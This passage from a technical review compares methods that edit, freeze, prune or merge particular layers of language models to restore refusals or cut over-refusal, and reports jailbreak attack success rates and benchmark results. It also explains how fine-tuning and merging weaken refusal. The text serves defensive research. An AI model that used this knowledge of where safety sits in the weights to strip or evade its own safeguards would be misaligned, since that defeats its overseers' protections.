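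Zhao and colleagues also edited other sets of layers in Mistral. The table shows the average success rate of the four jailbreak methods they tested on each set.

| Layers edited | Average attack success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 7.26 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25.5 | 7.13 |
| 26 | 86.8 | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 8.6 | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11.5 | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24.4 | 6.78 |

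They conclude that early layers are crucial to defence. But editing only layer 13, which the deletion test did not select, worked nearly as well as editing only layer 4 and reduced helpfulness less. Only layer 26 did badly. This may be because there are just a few layers between it and the targets at 29 to 31, so a change there has little opportunity to spread. If so, the table shows that an edit must come early enough to spread, but not where refusal is stored.

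The number of layers doesn't explain the results either. Editing eight layers (2 to 6 and 26 to 28) protected less well than editing layer 4 alone, even though the larger set includes layer 4. This is another sign that the effects of different layers don't simply add up. A comparison with eight layers outside 2 to 6, such as 10 to 17, is still missing.

The training target may matter more than the choice of layers. When Zhao and colleagues trained ordinary adapters on the same data in all of Mistral's layers, the five jailbreak methods still succeeded 48% of the time on average. Knowing the safety layers did not solve this, since adapters in those layers alone gave little protection against any attack except one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LED works because it corrects the output of several late layers, whereas adapter training corrects only the final output. LED also changes the weights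 directly instead of through low-rank adapters, which could explain part of the difference.

### Editing the last layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, reach almost the opposite choice of layer. Their method, DINM, needs only one example, made up of a jailbreak prompt, a safe reply and an unsafe reply. It runs both replies through the model and selects the layer where they differ most:

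toxic layer = the layer ℓ with the largest ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. DINM then trains only that layer's down_proj matrix, for a few steps. One part of the training error rewards the safe reply, and another penalises any change in the model's answer to an ordinary question. DINM also appends a sentence to every user's query, asking for a correct answer if the request is reasonable, and Wang and colleagues say that this sentence itself helps the model to reject unsafe requests.

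To test the edits, Wang and colleagues combined 540 harmful questions with 48 jailbreak templates and trained a classifier to judge the replies. They counted safe replies to questions and templates that the edit had not used, and to the harmful question without a template. The table shows the average share of safe replies and the side effects on two general tests.

| Model | Safe replies (%), before → after | Knowledge questions, before → after | Summarisation, before → after |
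|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.5 → 86.7 | 55.2 → 53.4 | 22.3 → 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 47.3 → 96.8 | 51.2 → 47.5 | 16.4 → 13.0 |

Changing one matrix with one example therefore had a large and general effect. It also reduced performance more than LED did, particularly in Mistral, whose summarisation score fell by about a fifth. Fluency scores fell in both models too, but they were measured on replies to malicious prompts, so the drop may partly reflect the repetitive wording of refusals. Neither general test measures over-refusal, a likely side effect of training a model so strongly towards safe replies.

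In a comparison on Mistral, the layer that DINM selected was the 32nd, which is the last. Wang and colleagues also applied the same edit to three other layers, and averaged five measures of safe replies. The unedited model scores 46.1% on this average. Editing the 1st, 15th or 31st layer gave 67.9%, 76.7% or 77.6%, and editing the 32nd gave 96.6%. So the selected layer was clearly the best of the four, but every layer they tried produced a substantial improvement. (Some of that improvement may come from the added sentence.)

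DINM's first step may well not detect anything about toxicity. Unlike Cao's measure of separation, its formula does not correct for the length of the activation vectors. That length tends to grow with depth, which gives late layers an advantage. If the formula nearly always selects the last layer, an editor could skip it and simply edit the last layer.

The results of LED and DINM are hard to reconcile if there is one right place to edit. LED changes early and middle layers of a Mistral-7B model, and editing layer 26 gave almost no benefit. DINM works best on the last layer of a Mistral-7B model. The methods use different attacks, training targets and matrices, so their success rates are not comparable. But both work well, which suggests that the best layer depends on the kind of edit as well as on the model. Hase and colleagues' idea that many layers could carry the same change would explain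 this.

### Reducing over-refusal

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProSafePrune*, edit weights for the opposite purpose, to stop a model from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They collect each weight matrix's outputs for three kinds of prompt (harmful, ordinary and "pseudo-harmful") and find the main directions of each. If P_h, P_o and P_p are the projections onto the harmful, ordinary and pseudo-harmful directions, then the part to remove is

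Ω = (I − P_o) P_h P_p

and the edited matrix is

W′ = (I − λΩ) W

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. For example, suppose that harmful prompts use a matrix's first and second output coordinates, pseudo-harmful prompts use the second and third, and ordinary prompts use the third. Only the second coordinate is in both of the first two groups and not in the ordinary one. With λ = 1 the edit sets it to zero, and with λ = 0.5 it halves it. Harmful prompts still use the first coordinate, so the model can still recognise them.

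The share of alarming but harmless prompts that Llama-2-7B answered rose from 49.2% to 84.5%, averaged over four test sets. Refusals of harmful prompts fell only slightly, from 100% to 98.5% on AdvBench and from 96% to 94% on JailbreakBench. The largest gain in harmless prompts answered was on OR-Bench, which Chen and colleagues also used to find the pseudo-harmful directions. On the other three test sets, the average still rose from 61.9% to 88.3%.

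To choose layers, they first measure how well the three kinds of prompt form separate clusters in each layer's activations. The measure is the silhouette score, which compares an activation's average distance a from others of its own kind with its average distance b from those of the nearest other kind:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The middle layers of Llama-2-7B score highest, but their average is only around 0.06, so the clusters overlap heavily. Chen and colleagues test 5 to 10 layers near the peak on 50 harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts, and keep the layers that give the best balance of refusals and answers.

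The measurement therefore narrows the set of candidates, and the final choice among them is made by trial and error. Because all the candidates are near the peak, the search cannot show whether pruning distant layers would have worked as well.

Over-refusal was also most visible outside the edited layers, so an editor who targeted its strongest signs would have chosen different layers. Chen and colleagues trained probes to detect harmfulness and applied them to harmless prompts with alarming words. In Llama-2, the probes gave these prompts high scores in the early and deep layers and lower scores in the middle layers. Pruning the middle layers reduced the deep layers' scores.

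### Choosing layers for safety training

The choice of layers seems to matter least in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, which trains low-rank adapters to make a model safer. The adapters start from directions that sparse autoencoders associate with safe behaviour. The next table compares different choices among Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers.

| Layers that supply the safety directions | Safe replies (%) |
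|---|---|
| 5 | 95.4 |
| 15 | 95.4 |
| 20 | 96.2 |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8 |
| All 26 | 92.4 |

An ordinary adapter, which starts from random values, gave 87.6% safe replies. Safety-based starting values raised this to as much as 96.8%, a gain of 9.2 points, while results for the three single layers differed by only 0.8 points. Layer 5 did as well as layer 15, although safe and unsafe examples separate far more clearly at layer 15.

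Differences this small may be due to chance. The test set has 3,297 examples, but nearly every rate in the paper is a multiple of 0.2%, as it would be if the scores came from 500 prompts. If so, layer 20 beat layer 5 by four prompts, and the four-layer set beat layer 20 by three. A rate of 96.2% on 500 prompts has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, not counting any variation between training runs.

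The drop to 92.4% with all 26 layers is probably too large to be sampling error, but noise from the added layers may not be the cause. Doubling the adapter's rank from 16 to 32 while keeping the four layers also lowered the rate to 92.4%, and halving the rank to 8 lowered it to 92.2%. The rate is about as sensitive to an ordinary training setting as to the choice of layers. Such settings may need retuning when the number of layers changes, so training all 26 layers with a lower learning rate might not lower the rate at all.

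It's also unclear which layers the training changed. The paper reports that the adapters make up about 0.02% of the model's parameters per layer and 0.24% in total, which is enough for 12 layers rather than four. If other layers also had adapters, the table compares only where the special starting point was placed, and training could still change weights elsewhere.

### How much does the choice of layer matter?

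The methods measure success differently, but we can compare them by how much of the benefit remains when an editor uses another layer, or another group of the same size. The benefit in each row is the improvement over the model without the intervention or, for the adapters, over an ordinary adapter.

| Intervention | Model | Reference layers | Other layers, and the share of the benefit they gave |
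|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing, Li and colleagues | gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 0–5: none; 12–17: none |
| LED, Zhao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 4 | 13: 94%; 26: 13% |
| DINM, Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 32nd | 1st: 43%; 15th: 61%; 31st: 62% |
| Adapters with safety directions | Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 5: 91%; 15: 91% |

Location mattered most when freezing layers. This makes sense because knowing what a behaviour depends on is more useful for preserving it than for changing it. If refusal depends on several layers in sequence, damage to any of them can break it, so an editor has to protect them all. To add refusals, an editor needs only one place from which a change can reach the output, and the residual stream has many.

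This conclusion is tentative because each row covers one model and a few alternative layers. The freezing result has the most support, because the other three models in that experiment show a similar pattern with unequal groups of layers.

### What a proper control would look like

Comparing a few chosen layers with the whole model changes both the location and the number of layers. To separate the two effects, researchers should apply the same intervention to other sets of layers of the same size and shape. For freezing, it is easy to test every position. A block of seven consecutive layers can start at 26 different places in a 32-layer model, so 26 short training runs would show whether the located block is the best, one of several good ones or merely better than the extremes. Scattered sets are too numerous to test them all, but a random sample is enough. By luck alone, the located set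 would beat all of 19 random sets of the same size only one time in 20.

Matching the number of layers is not enough, because the same learning rate can change behaviour much more in one layer than in another. Researchers should tune the edit strength separately for each set and compare the sets when they reduce helpfulness by the same amount. In LED, for instance, layers 2 to 9 stopped more attacks than the recommended set but lowered the MT-Bench score more, so it isn't clear which set is better. Researchers should also measure over-refusal and repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance.

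For methods that change a single layer, researchers could run a test like that of Hase and colleagues by editing each layer in turn and checking whether the layers with the highest localisation scores also give the best edits. They should also test a simple rule based on depth, such as "edit the last layer" for DINM. If the rule works as well as the localisation scores, an editor doesn't need to locate safety in each new model.

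One such test could use the published bands. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini both have 32 layers, but Li and colleagues place the safety layers at 6–12 in Llama-3-8B and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of each model on the same data, one with layers 6–10 frozen and the other with layers 11–15 frozen. If Llama-3-8B kept more of its refusals with layers 6–10 frozen, and Phi-3-mini kept more with layers 11–15 frozen, that would be good evidence that locating safety in a particular model gives an editor information beyond layer depth.

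## Does merging models layer by layer keep safety better than merging them uniformly?

A uniform merge uses the same coefficient in every layer. If refusal depends on some layers more than others, well-chosen coefficients for each layer should restore more refusal for the same loss of ability. Layer-wise methods have done better than uniform ones in most published comparisons, but few of these show that the choice of layers is the reason.

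### What uniform merging does to refusal

People often merge fine-tuned models to combine their skills, and check only whether the skills survive. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli et al., 2024) examines what happens to safety. According to *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel et al., 2025), its main result is that one unsafe model can dominate the merged model's behaviour while scores on ordinary tasks barely change. Roy, Patel and colleagues also credit it with showing that individually safe models can merge into an unsafe one. Testing each model beforehand can catch an unsafe one, but damage from the merging itself would show up only in the merged model.

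Some merges include an unaligned model on purpose. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, because post-training had made them overconfident. In Gemma-3-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a knowledge test rose from 0.02 before post-training to 0.53 after it. Their simplest merge adds a fraction λ of the difference between the two models' weights to the pretrained weights.

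For the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, the best merges used a λ of about 0.4 to 0.5 and were over 4 percentage points more accurate on this test than the aligned models. A λ of 0.5 removes half of the alignment difference from every layer. Toxicity rose as λ fell, although no merge was less safe than the pretrained model. Hu and colleagues suggest using different values of λ for different layers as future work. If refusal depends on a few layers, a merge could keep λ at 1 in those layers and lower it to 0.5 in the rest.

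The same arithmetic can repair a model. RESTA (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) adds a safety vector to a fine-tuned model, scaled by the same coefficient for every weight. Seth and colleagues' SafeTune library applies many repair methods and scores them on the same tests. The table shows their results for Task Arithmetic, the simplest form of uniform addition, as refusal rates averaged over seven sets of harmful prompts.

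| Model and fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After adding the safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.967 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 0.803 | 0.519 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 0.803 | 0.511 | 0.711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 0.781 | 0.136 | 0.680 |

Where fine-tuning had seriously damaged safety, adding the vector restored 68–84% of the lost refusals. After the mathematics training, which had done little damage, adding the vector raised refusals well above their original level. The vector came from extra preference training of the original chat model, so it could add caution that the chat model never had. Seth and colleagues don't report over-refusal rates for these merges, so some of the added refusals may be mistakes.

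Too large a coefficient can severely reduce both safety and skill. In a clinical assistant based on Llama-3.2-3B, adding the vector at full strength lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and accuracy on medical questions to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. With a coefficient of 0.2, the same method raised refusals and left accuracy almost unchanged. A comparison of uniform and layer-wise merging can therefore favour either method if one of them uses a badly chosen coefficient.

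### A merge with three layers

A result in Song and Zheng's survey helps to show when the choice of layers should matter. If two models are each close to a minimum of the loss (the training error), then

loss of their average − average of their losses ≤ (L/8) × (distance between them)²

where L is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. The squared distance is the sum of the squared distances in the separate layers. Suppose that a safety vector has the same length in every layer. Adding it at full strength to a quarter of the layers moves the model exactly as far as adding it at half strength to all of them. So changing fewer layers protects the model's skills no better than changing all of them gently, unless the chosen layers contribute more than their share of refusal.

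As an invented example, take a model with three layers and one weight in each. Fine-tuning has set all three weights to 2, the best values for the new task, and the task error is the sum of the squared changes from there. The safety vector is (1, 1, 1). Refusal depends mostly on the bottom layer:

refusal score = 6 × bottom change + 2 × middle change + 1 × top change

The model refuses reliably when the score is at least 6. A uniform merge needs a coefficient of 2/3 to reach that score, since 4 + 4/3 + 2/3 = 6. All three weights become 2.67, and the task error is 3 × (2/3)² = 1.33. A layer-wise merge can also reach 6 by adding the whole vector to the bottom layer and nothing to the others. The weights are then 3, 2 and 2, and the task error is 1.

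The next table shows task errors and adds a model in which all three layers matter equally, so each contributes 3 times its change. Every merge is just strong enough to reach a score of 6.

| Merge | Refusal mostly in the bottom layer | Refusal spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Same coefficient in every layer | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Bottom layer only | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Top layer only | 36.00 | 4.00 |
| Best possible coefficients | 0.88 | 1.33 |

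The bottom layer of the uneven model matters six times as much as the top layer, yet choosing it reduces the error only from 1.33 to 1.00. Choosing the top layer by mistake raises the error to 36. Seth and colleagues likewise say that the more targeted a real repair is, the more it depends on locating safety correctly. Zong and colleagues' transplants suggest that real layers also interact, so their contributions may not simply add up.

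### How SafeMERGE decides which layers to merge

SafeMERGE, which Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known layer-wise method. It repairs a fine-tuned model after training. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, and Seth and colleagues both ran it, and their descriptions fit together as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one. In each layer, this difference defines a safety subspace.
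2. Train an adapter on safety data. The same adapter serves for every task.
3. For each layer, take the change D that fine-tuning made and find its part inside the safety subspace, PD. Calculate the cosine similarity between D and PD.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, blend the fine-tuning change with the safety adapter's change S in fixed proportions. Otherwise leave the layer as it is.

If P is an ordinary projection, the rule is

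cos(D, PD) = ‖PD‖ / ‖D‖

new change = a D + (1 − a) S if the cosine is below τ, and D otherwise

For example, if half of D's energy lies inside the subspace, the cosine is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. With τ = 0.6 the layer stays unchanged, and with τ = 0.8 it is merged with the safety adapter.

The threshold τ also determines how many layers SafeMERGE merges. At τ = 0 it merges none. As τ approaches 1, nearly every layer fails the test and is merged, so the merge becomes uniform. The selected layers depend on how fine-tuning changed the model, so two medical models fine-tuned from the same model could need repairs in different layers. Li and colleagues' freezing method instead protects a fixed band of layers.

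The test is a strange measure of danger, though. If fine-tuning exactly reversed the safety training in some layer, D would be the safety vector with its sign changed. D would then lie entirely inside the subspace, so its cosine would be 1 and the layer would pass, although it had lost all its safety training. A change entirely outside the subspace scores 0 and fails, although it leaves the supposed safety directions alone. The filters that Ponkshe and colleagues tested rest on the opposite assumption, that changes inside the subspace are the dangerous ones.

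SafeMERGE's cosine test may also distinguish very little, because the alignment subspaces that Ponkshe and colleagues measured captured no more of a fine-tuning change than random subspaces did. If the same is true of SafeMERGE's subspaces, a layer's cosine mostly reflects the size of its subspace.

Roy and colleagues describe a different rule, in which SafeMERGE compares the fine-tuning change directly with the safety model's change, and replaces a failing layer's change instead of blending the two. That rule would catch a reversal of safety training, because the cosine between the two changes would be −1. It would also remove everything the replaced layers had learned about the task. Their SafeMERGE results may therefore come from a harsher method than the one Wang and colleagues and Seth and colleagues tested.

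### SafeMERGE and uniform merges on the same model

Seth and colleagues classify repairs by how much of the model they change, from the whole model through subspaces and layers to neurons and circuits. Their library includes examples of each kind, such as LoX for subspaces and PKE for neurons. However, they compare only two whole-model methods and SafeMERGE on a single damaged model, so the comparison cannot rank all these kinds of repair. That model is the clinical assistant, which they trained on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations. They tuned the strength of each repair separately. All figures are percentages.

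| Model | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Medical questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |
| After clinical fine-tuning | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 |
| Task Arithmetic (coefficient 0.2) | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| RESTA (coefficient 0.3) | 60.0 | 76.5 | 46.5 |
| SafeMERGE (threshold 0.95) | 72.0 | 92.0 | 53.1 |

SafeMERGE was the best of the three methods overall, but it tied with Task Arithmetic on HarmBench and led by 5.5 points on AdvBench. All the refusal rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 prompts per test, so the AdvBench lead would be 11 prompts. The library's standard scoring for AdvBench also relies on phrase matching. Medical accuracy may be better evidence, because SafeMERGE raised it slightly while both uniform methods lowered it.

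The two uniform methods differ by 12 points on HarmBench, a larger gap than the one between SafeMERGE and Task Arithmetic on any of the tests. The model refused fewer AdvBench prompts after repair with RESTA than before it. Details other than the choice of layers clearly have a large effect.

SafeMERGE may also have merged most of the layers in this experiment. If P is an ordinary projection, a cosine of 0.95 requires about 90% of the energy of a layer's change to lie inside the subspace, and few layers may meet that standard. Seth and colleagues do not report how many layers it merged. If it merged nearly all of them, its advantage must come from something other than layer selection. It may come from the blending, which shrinks the fine-tuning change as well as adding safety, whereas Task Arithmetic adds safety but keeps the whole fine-tuning change. Running SafeMERGE with a threshold of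 1, so that it merges every layer, would quickly test whether layer selection or blending explains the advantage, since the repair took only 4.3 seconds.

Other experiments with the library give little support to methods that target particular layers. Li and colleagues' method of freezing safety layers was one of several that barely improved on unprotected fine-tuning and did not carry over between model families. Average refusal rates with these methods were 0.22 or less. In a separate case, Seth and colleagues traced safety-related damage in a loan-assessment model mainly to its later layers. Strongly steering those layers, by changing their activations while the model ran, made the model much less useful, and gently steering early layers worked better. Because both strength and location changed, the comparison can't separate their effects. The improvement was also small, with refusals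 of discriminatory requests rising from 4.2% to 8.3%, which looks like a change from one prompt in 24 to two.

### SafeGene and its choice of layers

SafeGene gives each selected layer its own coefficient. Wang and colleagues first weaken an aligned model's safety slightly. They then train an adapter in every layer of the weakened model to imitate the original on harmful requests without changing the weakened model's answers to harmless ones. This gives a safety change for each layer, which they reuse for every model fine-tuned from the same starting model.

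To choose layers, they run harmful and harmless texts through the model and measure the average length of the activation vectors after each layer. The score for a layer is

contrast = average length on harmful texts − γ × average length on harmless texts

with negative values set to zero. The number γ controls how much a strong response to harmless text counts against the layer. They keep the layers with the highest contrast, multiply each one's safety change by a coefficient that starts at 1, and adjust only these coefficients on a small amount of safety data for the new task. A penalty discourages coefficients from moving far from 1, and another pushes unneeded ones towards zero.

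Like DINM's measure, the contrast is not corrected for the length of a layer's activations, so it can favour late layers. Suppose the average activation lengths for harmful and harmless texts are 12 and 10 in a layer near the bottom, and 105 and 100 in a layer near the top. With γ = 1, the contrasts are 2 and 5, so the upper layer ranks higher even though its average lengths differ by only 5%, compared with 20% in the lower layer. With γ = 1.1, the contrasts are 1 and 0, so the lower layer ranks higher. Length is also an indirect sign of safety, since a layer can distinguish harmful requests by the direction of its activations even if their lengths are the same.

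Wang and colleagues compared SafeGene with SafeMERGE and with SafeLoRA, which projects fine-tuning changes onto a safety subspace. They used the same models, fine-tuned on four classification and reasoning tasks, and gave each method that needed safety data the same amount. The table shows the average attack success rate, in percent, on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE | SafeGene |
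|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.4 | 47.5 | 40.6 | 37.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.4 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 42.0 | 32.0 |

Average task accuracy stayed within about half a point of the fine-tuned models' under every method. SafeMERGE reversed about four fifths of the safety damage in the larger model and all of it in the smaller one. SafeGene made both models safer than they were before fine-tuning, but its benefit varied widely by model family. Across three sets of harmful prompts, it reduced attack success by 21.5 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 4.4 points in Llama-3-8B.

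The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. The classifier used for the table labelled about 43% of the fine-tuned 7B model's replies unsafe across the three prompt sets. When Wang and colleagues had a different language model judge a sample of 2,400 replies, it found only 80 successful attacks, or 3.3%. SafeGene reduced that number to 11, so the effect is in the same direction under both judges. Wang and colleagues did not use the second judge to compare SafeGene with SafeMERGE, and they did not test for over-refusal.

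None of the methods in this comparison is a uniform merge, but an experiment on SafeGene comes close to testing one. Wang and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 in the selected layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success on BeaverTails, one of the prompt sets, still fell from 49.6% to about 36%, averaged over the four tasks. Adjusting each layer's coefficient lowered it only to 34.6%, so equal coefficients achieved about nine tenths of the improvement. The remaining tenth might not require separate coefficients either, because the adjustment also used safety data for the new task. A control with one shared coefficient, adjusted on the same data, would show whether the layers need different coefficients.

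Choosing layers by contrast helped somewhat. Keeping the best 70% of the safety changes gave better safety and accuracy than keeping all of them, and better safety than keeping a random 70%. But 70% of a 28-layer model is about 20 layers, and a random set of 20 would share at least 12 of them, and about 14 on average. Because the two sets overlap so much, a test with four or five layers would show much more clearly whether contrast finds the important ones.

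### Constraining directions instead of choosing layers

Roy and colleagues reject the layer as the natural unit. Their method, AlignMerge, starts from an aligned model and looks for a movement d through weight space that brings it close to several specialised models without losing safety. The movement minimises the sum of three terms:

- the distance from the merged model to the specialised models
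- a penalty for moving along directions that affect safety
- a penalty if an overall alignment score falls below a minimum.

The method measures distances with the Fisher information matrix, which shows how much the model's output probabilities change when its weights move slightly in each direction. To find the directions that affect safety, the method calculates this matrix on safety prompts and keeps the directions that change the probabilities most. If one of these directions has a sensitivity of 4, moving the weights 0.5 along it adds 4 × 0.5² = 1 to the penalty, before the penalty is multiplied by its overall coefficient. Moving along a direction outside this set adds nothing to this penalty.

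The alignment score measures how well safe and unsafe examples form separate clusters in the activations. In one of Roy and colleagues' illustrative examples, the original model scores 0.90 and the merged model must keep 95% of that, or 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 gets no penalty, while one that scores 0.84 gets a penalty of (0.855 − 0.84)², or 0.000225, before weighting.

The next table gives their main results for Llama-3-8B. The last two merges leave out one of AlignMerge's safety penalties.

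| Model | Toxic replies (%) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-aligned model before merging | 6.1 | 69.2 |
| Uniform average | 22.7 | 78.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8 | 77.4 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 79.6 |
| AlignMerge without the penalty on directions | 14.7 | 79.1 |
| AlignMerge without the minimum score | 13.9 | 79.0 |

SafeMERGE produced about half as many toxic replies as the uniform average, and its reasoning score was only one point lower. The averages for four other model families are similar, with 12.4% toxic replies for SafeMERGE and 23.4% for uniform averaging. Layer-wise merging has a much clearer lead here than in Seth and colleagues' experiment. However, the comparison includes only one uniform merge, and an editor could give the safety-aligned model more weight and accept a somewhat lower reasoning score. Whether SafeMERGE beats every uniform merge depends on the results at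 other weightings.

AlignMerge produced fewer toxic replies than SafeMERGE and scored higher on reasoning, without selecting any layers. With either of its two safety penalties alone, it produced more toxic replies than SafeMERGE. If these results hold up, the important choice when merging is which directions to protect, and those directions may extend through the whole model.

Toxicity scores don't measure refusal, though, because polite, accurate instructions for making a weapon contain no toxic language, and a refusal might contain some if it quotes an insult. Roy and colleagues also asked a language model to grade alignment, and AlignMerge scored 8.4 compared with SafeMERGE's 7.9. But the results table doesn't include refusal rates for harmful requests or over-refusal rates, so it is hard to compare with the other experiments.

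### Does uneven density explain LSSF's results?

Zhou and colleagues' LSSF adjusts the safety vector matrix by matrix instead of layer by layer. RESTA is the natural comparison because it adds the whole vector without projecting it. The table gives the score on the new task, followed by the share of AdvBench requests refused. For Yahoo Answers, a set of questions to sort by topic, the task score is accuracy. For medical dialogue, it is BLEU, which measures shared wording with reference answers.

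| Model and task | No repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Yahoo Answers | 0.63 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yahoo Answers | 0.68 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.68 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical dialogue | 0.44 / 0.11 | 0.18 / 0.91 | 0.42 / 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical dialogue | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.42 / 0.99 |

LSSF did at least as well as RESTA on every measure in the table, but its lead varied by model. On Yahoo Answers, it was far ahead with Llama and only slightly ahead with Qwen. RESTA's result for Llama is suspicious because the model lost most of its accuracy and still answered two thirds of the harmful requests. The clinical assistant failed in the same way when Seth and colleagues added the safety vector at full strength. Zhou and colleagues' main text gives only one RESTA result for each setting, so it does not show whether a smaller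 coefficient would have avoided this failure.

They also compared LSSF with DARE, which drops a random part of a weight difference and enlarges the rest to compensate. They used both methods to add safety to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, with the difference from training a safety adapter. DARE raised AdvBench refusals as much as LSSF did, but the model merged with it scored only 31.9 on reasoning and 56.9 on following instructions, whereas the one merged with LSSF roughly kept the original model's scores. DARE selects weights without regard to what they do, so this is good evidence that *some* structured choice helps. (In a second version of the test, six of DARE's seven scores are identical to those of the safety-trained model before merging, which looks like a copying error.)

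However, LSSF differs from both methods in several ways. It projects the safety vector, gives each matrix its own number of directions, and can enlarge the part along the strongest directions. Only the varying number of directions depends on uneven density. The main text reports no merge that uses the same number of directions for every matrix, so the results do not show that uneven density explains the gain.

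Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that a matrix may not need the exact number of directions that its density implies, because stronger directions may make up for having fewer of them. At an entropy threshold of 0.5, which keeps fewer directions, the repaired model was noticeably less safe than at 0.8 or above, where it refused nearly all harmful requests. Giving more weight to the strongest directions at 0.5 made up the difference and lowered the BLEU score only slightly. A weight of about 2.5 was enough, but it enters their formula twice, so it multiplies the strongest direction by 2.5², or 6.25.

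The main text also doesn't report over-refusal rates for the repaired models. Their Yahoo Answers scores show that they still sort ordinary questions correctly, but such questions rarely resemble harmful requests.

Zhou and colleagues could test the role of density by selecting the same fraction of directions from every matrix, with the same total as the entropy rule chose. They would then adjust the strength of this merge and LSSF's until both models kept the same task accuracy, and compare how often each refuses harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming. If the merge with equal fractions did as well, projection would explain LSSF's advantage, and editors would not need to measure density.
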